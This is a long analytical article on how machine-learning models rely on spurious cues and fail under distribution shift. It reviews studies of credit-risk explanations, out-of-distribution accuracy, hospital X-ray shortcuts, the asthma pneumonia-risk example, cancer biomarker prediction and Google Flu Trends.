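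In one experiment, the networks predicted which of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan would default. Among networks with similar accuracy, the customer's latest repayment status was the most important input in 34% and the least important in another 34%. The customer's sex was the most important input in roughly a tenth. Some inputs appeared to raise the predicted risk in one network and lower it in another. After adjusting for differences in settings, the average similarity between networks, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 73.9 for their predictions and 52.8 for the explanations of those predictions.

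These two averages are not really comparable. Kumar and colleagues scaled similarity separately for predictions and explanations, setting the most similar pair of networks to 100 and the least similar to 0. A few unusually different pairs could therefore raise one average without affecting the other.

The networks had also learned very little. They were right about 78% to 80% of the time, but 77.9% of the customers did not default, so a model that always predicted repayment would have done almost as well. Their similar predictions and unstable input rankings are therefore not surprising. The SHAP values were also approximations, so some of the variation may come from the method. The study shows that a bank could get very different explanations from equally accurate models, but it does not show how much those models actually differed in their reliance on each input.

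Kumar and colleagues found that logistic regression gave consistent explanations, and they suggest using simpler models like it where consistency matters. But a consistent explanation isn't necessarily right. If two inputs, x₁ and x₂, always move together, a linear method that favours small weights will use their average every time, although either input alone would fit the data just as well.

#### Agreement during the financial crisis

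Kumar and colleagues found that models agreed more in a crisis, contrary to what the example of the two bonds might suggest. They trained two kinds of network to predict the returns of shares in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. For each network, they calculated the proportion of the other networks whose predictions correlated strongly with its own. Across both kinds, the average proportion was 0.24 in a test covering 2005 and 2006, and 0.59 in a test covering July 2007 to December 2008. The size of the increase is uncertain, because the paper doesn't make clear whether a "strong" correlation meant the same thing in both periods.

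One possible reason is that share prices tend to fall together in a crisis. When inputs move together more closely than before, models that rely on different inputs will agree more. The models should disagree in the other kind of stress, when inputs that used to move together stop doing so.

The networks' average error rose from 0.066 in the earlier test to 0.11 in the crisis, so their agreement with one another was not a sign of accuracy. Kumar and colleagues warn that many firms using such models could all react the same way at once.

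### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues (2021) compared models across environments and found that those with higher accuracy in the training environment generally also had higher accuracy in the new one, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this pattern has often been read as evidence that harmful cues are rare, since models that owed their high accuracy to such cues should do worst when the cues fail.

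The pattern concerns the order of the models, and it can hold even if all of them do much worse in the new environment. The function Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy of 50% to 0, 84% to 1 and 97.7% to 2. The pattern holds if there is a positive constant a such that, for every model, Φ⁻¹ of its accuracy in the training environment is close to a times Φ⁻¹ of its accuracy in the new one. Suppose a is 2. A model that scores 84% in training then scores 69% in the new environment, and one that scores 97.7% scores 84%. The second model is still more accurate than the first, but an operator who expected it to score 97.7% would see about seven times as many errors as expected.

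The pattern also has exceptions. According to Salaudeen and colleagues, Teney and colleagues (2023) tested a more diverse set of models and found real datasets on which the relation was weak or reversed.

### Subsets on which better models do worse

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the positive relation is often a product of averaging. A small invented example shows how this can happen. Three models classify 100 images from a new environment, of which 70 are ordinary and 30 contain a misleading cue:

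| Accuracy in the training environment | 70 ordinary images | 30 misleading images | All 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 60% | 67% |
| 85% | 80% | 50% | 71% |
| 90% | 90% | 40% | 75% |

Over all the images, the models keep their order. On the misleading images, the order reverses.

In real data, nobody knows in advance which images are misleading. The researchers' method, OODSelect, looks for them in four steps:

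1. Train a large number of varied models in the original environment and measure their accuracy there.
2. Record which examples from the new environment each model gets right.
3. Fix a subset size and search for the subset of that size on which accuracy has the most negative correlation with accuracy in the original environment. The program gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually, because it could never try every possible subset.
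4. Calculate the correlation again on the same subset, using models that played no part in the search.

They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset. For each of five tests, the table gives the largest subset they report, with correlations over all examples and within that subset. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less.

| New environment | Examples | Largest subset | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
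|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments about another group | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs from another location | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |

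In two datasets of object images, the largest subsets contained 30% and 6% of the examples. Random subsets kept the positive relation. The correlation was usually close to zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so the method wasn't simply finding difficult images.

These results vary in strength. A subset counted if its correlation was about −0.3 or lower, a lenient threshold. The X-ray result doesn't depend on that threshold, because a subset with 70% of the images had a correlation of −0.83. (For the subset of 55,000, the paper gives −0.60 in one place and −0.46 in another.) The result for hospital 5 is much weaker, because its rank correlation is positive, so a few unusual models probably caused the negative figure. By rank correlation, the largest subset with a clearly reversed order has 15,000 slides, about 10% of the total.

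#### Whether choosing the subset afterwards weakens the result

A search for test examples that reverse the ranking of two models can succeed even if neither model relies on a spurious cue. Suppose one model is right on 90% of 1,000 images and the other on 80%, and their errors are random and unrelated. On average, both are right on 720 images, only the better model on 180, only the worse model on 80, and neither on 20. Discarding 101 of the 180 images that only the better model gets right leaves 899, of which the worse model gets 800 right and the better model 799. The ranking has reversed on about 90% of the data by selection alone, so the size of such a subset is little evidence of a spurious cue by itself.

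Step 4 is the main protection against this. If the models' errors were unrelated, a subset chosen to reverse the order of some models would not reverse the order of others. The negative relation usually persisted among models the search had not used, so the models must share some tendency to fail on the same examples. Similar architectures might explain part of this tendency, so the researchers also kept whole families of models out of the search. The relation on the X-rays was then weaker but still negative.

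The researchers tested the subsets on new models, but they used the same X-rays, slides and comments that the search had chosen and held out no images. The result therefore doesn't show what share of future patients would fall into such a group, or how a hospital could recognise them. The 77% is the most that a search could find in one dataset, so it is better read as an upper figure than as an estimate.

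A clear description of the subset would let people look for the same failure in new data, but the descriptions so far are vague. In the X-ray data, a category called "Pleural Other" applied to 68% of the subset and 61% of all the images, so it wouldn't help much in identifying who is at risk. The researchers also asked AI models what set the selected pictures apart, but the answers, such as "extreme weather conditions", were not consistent or robust.

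Differences in labelling, rather than a cue such as a scanner mark, could also explain a reversed order. The X-ray collections follow different labelling guidelines. If the new hospital labels borderline cases differently, the models that learned the old rule best will disagree most with the new labels. Comparison with the hardest examples doesn't rule this out, because it mainly addresses errors that are spread evenly. Vision-language models that had no further training on these tasks still showed a strong positive correlation on the subsets (0.94 for the X-rays). This counts somewhat against the labelling explanation, because if the labels were the whole problem, better models of this kind should also have scored worse. But Salaudeen and colleagues caution that both environments may be new to these models, or that both may have been in their training data.

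The experiment shows that accuracy on the line doesn't rule out harmful cues, because a strong positive correlation overall can coexist with a negative one in a large part of the data. In Jarvis's article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. The experiment doesn't support this claim, because a negative correlation shows only a tendency among many models. The top model need not come last, and the difference in accuracy could be small.

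Averages can also hide failures in groups that researchers define beforehand. *Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval* tests how well models predict the effects of drugs on cells from a tissue type absent from their training data. Performance falls only slightly by the usual measures, because they mostly reflect differences between drugs. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, the correlation between predicted and actual responses fell from 0.43 to 0.29 for one type of model.

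### Out-of-distribution tests that miss known cues

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, examined whether out-of-distribution tests can detect reliance on a cue if in-distribution tests can't. They used models trained on the SQuAD dataset to answer questions by selecting a phrase from a passage. They ranked the models by their scores on five other datasets, and separately by their reliance on five known cues, such as the distance between a candidate answer and words from the question.

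To measure reliance, they divided SQuAD's held-out questions into those that a cue could solve and those it couldn't, and calculated how much accuracy fell from the first group to the second. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they agree on half of all pairs. The table's last column comes from a further experiment, in which they trained one type of model on each dataset and measured its average loss of accuracy when the cues didn't help.

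| Dataset | Agreement with the ranking by reliance (τ) | Loss of accuracy after training on this dataset |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution test) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

A τ of 0.09 means that the two rankings agree on about 55% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The ranking from the in-distribution test agreed on 85%. A developer who used NaturalQuestions to choose the most robust model would have done worse than one who used only the in-distribution test.

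Štefánik and colleagues attribute this partly to cues that the datasets share. A model that relies on a cue will also do well on a dataset from a different source if the same cue works there. But shared cues can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA gave the best ranking even though training on it produced one of the models most reliant on such cues. The researchers suspect that the unusual formats of SearchQA and NaturalQuestions also distort their results.

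The high figure for the in-distribution test may be inflated. The test uses the same SQuAD questions as the measure of reliance, so the two rankings share some random error. Questions that can't be answered from a cue may also be harder for other reasons. The comparison covers only cues that researchers had already identified, so even TriviaQA's 0.81 doesn't show that the dataset would expose an unknown cue. An out-of-distribution test is informative about a cue only if the link between the cue and the answer changes in the new data, and checking that requires knowing the cue.

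### Testing on the user's own data

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026), in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, argue that no general benchmark can show how well a model will perform in a new setting. They give the example of an animal-recognition network trained on more than 3 million photographs from 18 studies across the United States. Its accuracy was about 97% within its training domain but as low as 36% on other datasets from the same region. They conclude that even a large and varied training set doesn't guarantee that a model will transfer.

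Their article is an opinion piece that draws on selected cases. It goes too far in suggesting that most or all current measures of transferability are severely misleading outside tightly constrained uses, since the accuracy-on-the-line results show that ordinary scores often rank models correctly on average. But users of a wildlife camera need to know whether the chosen model will be right 97% or 36% of the time, and they can't learn that from a ranking.

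O'Shea-Wheller and Murray recommend that researchers publish their test images and state the conditions under which they expect a model to work. They also want more papers to link to tools that let readers try the model on their own labelled images. Such tests would catch many failures that come from moving a model to a new place, without anyone having to guess which cue the model relies on.

A test on the user's own data would not show how the model behaves under stress that the user hasn't yet experienced. If x₁ and x₂ have always moved together in that data, the three models from the first example will pass with identical scores.

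A second model that predicts when the first is likely to be wrong might help, but it can also fail in a new setting. *Prediction transfer does not imply reliability transfer in single-cell foundation models* tests such predictors on models of individual cells. A predictor trained in one biological setting sometimes worked well in another and sometimes poorly, and its performance in the same target setting often depended on which setting it had been trained in.

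## Studies of medical models across hospitals and patient groups

Medical researchers often test a model at another hospital, which changes the patients, the machines and the record-keeping at once. They can also compare only patients within the same data who share a suspected cue, such as tumours of the same grade. If the model had been relying on that cue, its accuracy should fall, because the cue no longer distinguishes them.

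### Pneumonia detection at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both together. They kept a third set, from a hospital network in Indiana, for testing. The three sets contained 158,323 images. The table gives each model's AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it.

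| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 when their test images were combined, but much lower on either hospital's images alone. This is probably because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Mount Sinai therefore supplied about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test, and NIH about 80% of the other images. Zech and colleagues calculated that rating every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than any NIH image would score 0.861.

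A network that the researchers trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray, but it could also identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital from most of the regions alone with at least 95% certainty.

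This shows only that the information was available to the pneumonia model, but the model's scores are what we would expect if it used that information. Suppose a model ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and ordered the images within each hospital as well as the joint model did. Its AUROC on the combined test would be about 0.93, the same as the joint model's.

The 0.815 in Indiana was the highest score of the three models there, so the fall from 0.931 does not show that the cue harmed performance. However, only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, too few to rank the models reliably. The clearest effect of combining the hospitals' data was to inflate the internal score.

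Zech and colleagues tested the explanation by building five training sets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC, both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
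| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The internal score rose whenever the hospitals' pneumonia rates differed, regardless of which hospital had the higher rate. With equal rates, the internal and Indiana scores were almost the same. The Indiana scores were lower for all four sets with unequal rates, but their margins of error are about ±0.09, so this is weaker evidence that the cue made the models worse at a new hospital.

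#### Drops that the hospital cue cannot explain

The models trained on a single hospital's images also did worse at the other large hospital. They can't have relied on the hospital's identity as a cue, because all their training images came from the same hospital.

Several other differences could be responsible. Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average, compared with 47 at NIH, and most of its images came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's images were also labelled by a looser standard than those at the other two sites, because the software counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility. A model could therefore score differently at the two hospitals even if it produced the same output for the same lungs.

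Cues within a hospital might also have contributed. Another network correctly identified whether a portable Mount Sinai X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department for all 6,254 test images. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with light and dark reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. A model trained and used at only one hospital can therefore still rely on such cues.

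### COVID-19 detectors trained on mismatched collections

In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed that many of these groups had taken all their COVID-19 images from one source and all their other images from another. The source, which was only a strong predictor of the diagnosis at Zech and colleagues' hospitals, was therefore a perfect predictor in these datasets, and so was any consistent difference between the sources.

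DeGrave and colleagues assembled a dataset in the same way. The COVID-19 images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays, gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers, and the others came from the 112,120 NIH images. They also assembled a second dataset, which they expected to be safer, from two collections published by one research team in Valencia, Spain. It had 1,596 COVID-19 images and 96,270 others.

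Networks trained on either dataset did well on held-out images from the same dataset and poorly on images from the other. Those trained on the first lost half of their predictive performance. The Valencia data was not much safer, perhaps because the COVID-19 images came from several hospitals and the others from only one, and the two groups of images covered different periods.

The researchers checked other explanations before blaming cues. Simpler models had the same problem, so the size of the network wasn't the cause. The meaning of "positive" might also have differed between the two sets of images. Images chosen for scientific papers probably show clear signs of disease, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and some patients who tested positive may have had normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Valencia image as positive only if a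 radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

#### How the researchers traced the cues

The first analysis used heatmaps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the markers that label the patient's left or right side, arrows added to the image, or the image's edges.

They then trained two image generators, one to make an X-ray without COVID-19 look as if it came from the COVID-19 collection, and the other to do the reverse. Training penalized the generators when an image converted and then converted back did not match the original. This discouraged needless changes, so the alterations show how the two collections differ. The generators changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

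The classifiers reliably changed their answers for the converted images. This doesn't show which alteration mattered, because the lungs and the markers changed together. The researchers therefore edited one feature at a time. In one pair of images, they swapped the side markers between a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it:

- For the patient with COVID-19, the model's odds of disease fell by a factor of about 280. None of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size lowered them as much.
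- For the patient without COVID-19, the odds rose by a factor of about a million. Only four of the 1,000 random swaps raised them more.

In another image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the COVID-19 images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These single examples show that a marker or the patient's position can outweigh everything else in an image, but not how often this happened.

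#### Cues that pass the external test

Some cues work at more than one hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that, in both datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. If men tested positive more often than women in both places, a model could use sex as a cue and still do well at the new hospital. The same could be true of recorded race, which networks can also recognise in X-rays.

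They conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, but they showed only that these cues can be recognised in both datasets, not how much the COVID-19 models used them. A good overall score at a new hospital can also hide a large group of patients for whom the usual ranking of models is reversed, as OODSelect found in chest X-rays.

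A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for cues by training networks that could respond to only one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images from the rest, that property is a possible cue. Sharpness and contrast were possible cues in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals, including the Valencia team's COVID-19 collection. These three datasets may still contain other cues, such as side markers or the patient's position.

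### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

A correlation can hold at every hospital and still fail once doctors act on it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a project from the mid-1990s. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

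The researchers also tried a less accurate method that produced written rules. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The doctors on the project thought this was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) later added in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that people with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier.

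An example with invented numbers shows why the prediction would have been dangerous. Suppose 4% of asthmatic patients die if they receive intensive care and 20% die if they don't. If 95% receive it, their overall death rate is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 20% = 4.8%. This is well below the 11% death rate among all patients in one of the project's datasets, so an accurate model would class them as low-risk. If hospitals then sent most of them home and only 10% received intensive care, their death rate would be 0.10 × 4% + 0.90 × 20% = 18.4%. The rate would rise because most patients would no longer get the treatment that had kept it low, even though the biology of asthma would be the same.

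Tests on past records could not have revealed this problem, because the model's predictions were correct for patients who received the usual care. A test at another hospital would also have missed it if doctors there treated asthmatic patients as urgent cases. A model retrained on the new records would eventually predict a higher risk for asthmatic patients, but only after more of them had died.

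Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. In the NIH data, X-rays that show this condition often also show the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A network that detects the tube might do well at many hospitals but miss untreated patients in the emergency department, for whom a diagnosis is most useful.

#### Why a readable model mattered

The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. They could have corrected it for asthma, for example by retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they had found the asthma pattern only because it appeared as a rule in another model. They worried, for instance, that pregnant women might also have received especially intensive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk.

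Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used a generalised additive model on data from 14,199 of the project's patients. This kind of model has a curve for each feature that shows how much each value adds to or subtracts from the predicted risk. They also included a few terms for pairs of features. The model's AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so making the model readable did not reduce accuracy here.

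Its curves showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more intensive care. A user can correct such a model by setting a curve to zero or redrawing it, but someone must first recognise that the curve is wrong, which would be harder for a blood test than for asthma.

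The doctors' explanation fits the data, but testing it by withholding intensive care would be unethical. Also, nobody inspected the neural network to confirm that it had learned the asthma pattern. The researchers inferred that it had because the rules and logistic regression had both learned it.

Whether the pattern is a fault also depends on what the model is for. Caruana points out that an insurer that wants to forecast deaths under current care should count asthma as lowering the risk. The link is stable for that purpose because the forecast doesn't change anyone's treatment.

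### Cancer biomarkers within patient subgroups

Researchers can sometimes detect a cue that works at every hospital by comparing patients who all share it. A team led by Muhammad Dawood did this in a 2026 study in Nature Biomedical Engineering of models that predict biomarkers, such as genetic mutations, from microscope images of tumours. The University of Warwick summarises the study in *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*. Doctors use biomarkers to choose treatments, and predicting them from an image would be faster and cheaper than a molecular test. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026).

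Biomarkers often occur together. For example, mutations in the BRAF gene are more common in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. A model might therefore seem to predict BRAF mutations when it has learned only to recognise MSI. Suppose 1,000 tumours divide as follows:

| | BRAF mutation | No BRAF mutation |
|---|---|---|
| MSI | 75 | 75 |
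| No MSI | 34 | 816 |

A model that detects MSI perfectly and uses nothing else to predict BRAF status would have an AUROC of 0.80 on these tumours. It would give all 150 tumours with MSI the same score, so its AUROC among them would be 0.5, no better than guessing.

In the real data, accuracy fell substantially when the researchers looked only at tumours with MSI, or only at high-grade breast cancers. A tumour's grade describes how abnormal its cells look under a microscope, and pathologists already record it. For some biomarkers, the models scored just over 80%, only a little better than the score of around 75% for a prediction from the grade alone. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable Shortcuts* reports that the team also used permutation tests, which compare a result with those from randomly shuffled data.

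Comparing patients within a subgroup avoids some of the uncertainty of testing a model at another hospital, because the images, laboratories and labels stay the same. But a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the model used the wrong feature. If a mutation itself makes cells look more abnormal, the tumour's grade is partly an effect of the mutation, and comparing only tumours of the same grade removes some of the genuine evidence. Tumours within a subgroup are also more alike, which can make them harder to tell apart by any method. BRAF and MSI are a clearer case, because a model that can't find BRAF mutations among tumours with MSI can't replace a BRAF test in those patients. Like G-AUDIT, the method works only for cues that someone has recorded.

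*Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, notes that studies label tumours for MSI using different tests, including protein staining and DNA testing, which sometimes disagree about the same tumour. A change of test can therefore lower a model's score, just as a change in the labelling of pneumonia can. The review also lists staining, scanners, image compression and the mix of patients among the possible reasons for a drop at a new site. To distinguish these from a spurious cue, researchers would need to change one at a time, for example by scanning the same slides on two machines or running both tests on the same tumours.

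## Reports from deployed systems when conditions changed

When a deployed system fails, outsiders often have only its past outputs and the operator's explanation. They can't check whether it relied on a spurious cue by editing the inputs and running the model again, as researchers can with a hospital's X-ray model. These failures show the harm a change in conditions can do, but a spurious correlation is only one possible cause. The relationship the model was meant to learn may itself have changed, or the people who record the correct answers may have started recording something different.

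### How Google Flu Trends chose its search terms

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used Google searches to estimate the percentage of US doctor visits that involved flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published this percentage weekly, with a delay of one to two weeks, while Google's estimates took about a day.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, did not decide in advance which searches had to do with flu. They took 50 million of the most common queries and calculated each one's share of all searches, week by week, in nine regions. They then tested how well each query could reproduce the CDC's figures on its own, using the formula

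logit(I) = a × logit(Q) + error

where I is the percentage of visits for flu-like illness, Q is the query's share of searches, a is a number fitted to the data, and logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)). They ranked the queries by their average correlation with the CDC's figures and tried combining different numbers of the top ones. The fit to held-out data was best with 45. The final model had a single input, the combined share of those 45 queries, so no query had a weight of its own.

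The researchers fitted this model to 128 weeks of data from each region, or 1,152 points in all. Its estimates for 42 later weeks had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

Searches about high school basketball, the best-known detail of the case, ranked in the top 100 for predicting flu because the basketball season coincides with the flu season, but the model didn't use them. All of the top 45 queries were related to illness. Of the queries ranked 46th to 100th, 19 had nothing to do with flu, and they made up 56% of the search volume in that group. The model's fit dropped steeply when the researchers added the 81st query, "oscar nominations".

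Some queries in a search this large will match by chance. The 1,152 points came from the same four winters, and flu levels change gradually, so neighbouring weeks and regions carry much of the same information. If the points were equivalent to only 20 independent observations, about 15,000 out of 50 million series of random numbers would correlate above 0.7 with the flu figures. More winters of data would remove these chance matches but not the queries about basketball, because the basketball season will coincide with the flu season next winter too. A test on a held-out winter can therefore detect overfitting, but not a spurious correlation with the time of year.

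The CDC also supplied no figures for the months outside the flu season, so nobody had fitted or tested the model on a summer.

### The missed outbreak of 2009

In the spring of 2009, a new flu virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", spread across the United States. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, found that Google Flu Trends missed this first wave completely. Google's national estimate of illness above the usual level for the time of year was about 3% of the CDC's. In New York City, flu-like illness peaked at 14.3% of emergency department visits, while Google's estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%.

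The model's search terms offer a partial explanation. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by staff at Google and the CDC, compared the original model with an updated one that Google introduced in September 2009. The table shows each main topic's share of search volume in the two models.

| Topic of the search | Original model | Updated model |
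|---|---|---|
| Complications, such as pneumonia | 42% | 6% |
| Related diseases, such as strep throat | 16% | under 1% |
| Antibiotics | 12% | 0% |
| Cold and flu remedies | 12% | 4% |
| Specific flu symptoms, such as fever | 6% | 39% |
| General flu symptoms | 2% | 30% |

The original model therefore relied mostly on searches about things that accompany flu in an ordinary winter. Cook and colleagues built separate models from single queries to see which queries had failed. Before the pandemic, the models for "symptoms of flu", "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" all followed the CDC's figures closely. During the pandemic, the "symptoms of flu" model still did, but the other two gave estimates that were clearly too low. This is good evidence that the link between flu and searches about its complications depended on the kind of outbreak.

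But it doesn't explain the whole failure, because models built from all but one of the topics gave estimates that were too low. Cook and colleagues suggest that people may use different search terms when they catch flu in summer. They also cite evidence that people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic. That would have raised the CDC's figure relative to the number of people who were ill, so the meaning of the prediction target had partly changed.

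The two studies also disagree about how badly the model did, largely because of the statistic they used. Cook and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.29 between the original model's estimates and the CDC's figures in the first wave, but 0.91 over the whole pandemic, and conclude that the model performed well overall. Olson and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.95 even in the first wave, probably because they included two weeks of intense news coverage that Cook and colleagues left out. But Olson and colleagues point out that the correlation can be high even when the estimates are far too large or small. Estimates that rise and fall in step with the true figures, but by only a tenth as much, still have a correlation of 1. For the same reason, the correlation of 0.97 in the original test didn't mean that the model was 97% accurate, although *Social media*, a review of outbreak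 surveillance, describes it that way.

The updated model had a correlation of 0.945 with the CDC's figures for the first wave. But Google had included those weeks in the training data, so this doesn't show that the model would have detected another unfamiliar outbreak.

### The overestimates of 2011 to 2013

The updated model later made the opposite error and overestimated flu-like illness. For the week starting 13 January 2013, its estimate was 10.56% of doctor visits, compared with the CDC's 4.52%. About 69% of the model's search volume came from searches about flu symptoms, which most people would have considered sensible to use.

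In *Google Disease Trends*, Copeland, Romano and colleagues at Google (2013) suggest that the model overestimated flu because heavy news coverage of the season led worried people to search. The software removed the sudden spikes in searches that usually last three to seven days after a news story, but it did not detect a surge that lasted all season. Google already knew that publicity could distort the model, because searches for one of its queries rose immediately after The New York Times printed it in 2008. Ginsberg and colleagues had also warned in their original paper that panic among healthy people could inflate the estimates.

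Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, doubt that news coverage was the main cause of Google Flu Trends' overestimates. The estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011, and they were already about 65% too high in the first week of 2012, a year before the coverage that Google blamed. Lazer and colleagues think that changes to Google's search engine were probably part of the cause. Google announced in June 2011 that its results would suggest additional searches, and in February 2012 that searches for symptoms such as fever and cough would return possible diagnoses. Someone who looked up flu might then search for flu treatments, which would raise the search count without anyone else falling ill.

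The timing fits this explanation, and searches for flu treatments rose and fell with the model's errors. But people alarmed by the news might also look up treatments, so this pattern doesn't rule out Google's explanation.

Lazer and colleagues also argue that news coverage was probably at least as heavy during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the 2009 pandemic, when the updated model's estimates were fairly accurate. This evidence is weaker than it seems because Google had fitted the updated model to data from both periods, and the selection process would have favoured search terms that those scares did not distort.

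An invented example shows why the number of searches can't settle the dispute. Suppose that 2% of people are ill in a normal week, and that 30% of them search for flu, along with 0.2% of healthy people. Three quite different changes would each double the total:

| | People who are ill | Ill people who search | Healthy people who search | All people who search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week | 2% | 30% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
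| Real epidemic | 4.7% | 30% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Alarming news | 2% | 30% | 1% | 1.6% |
| Search engine prompts ill people | 2% | 70% | 0.2% | 1.6% |

Researchers can use the CDC's figures to rule out a real epidemic, but only after a delay. To distinguish the last two rows, they would also need to know who was searching and what had prompted them. Google had this kind of information in its logs, at least for searches that began with a click on a suggestion. Outsiders did not even have the list of search terms, which Google kept secret because publishing it would have distorted the counts. Olson and colleagues say this secrecy made it hard to identify why the system failed.

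Wojcik, Bijral and colleagues (2021), in *Survey data and human computation for improved flu tracking*, collected a better kind of evidence. They surveyed 654 people who had agreed to let researchers track their browsing, and asked whether anyone in the household had been ill. They also had people sort the searches by hand to separate likely signs of illness from searches about the news, such as "Obama sore throat". But the data are from 2015, too late to explain the earlier errors.

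Later studies suggest that both proposed mechanisms are realistic. *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* found that flu searches matched the level of flu-like illness less closely in 2020–21 than in earlier years, but remained strongly correlated with news coverage of flu. In *Infodemiologists Beware*, Myburgh (2022) compared data on the same topics downloaded before and after Google changed a tool that gives researchers data on health searches. In the weekly data for 2022, the median correlation between the old and new values was only 0.262. A company can therefore alter the inputs to other people's models without any change in public health or in what people search for.

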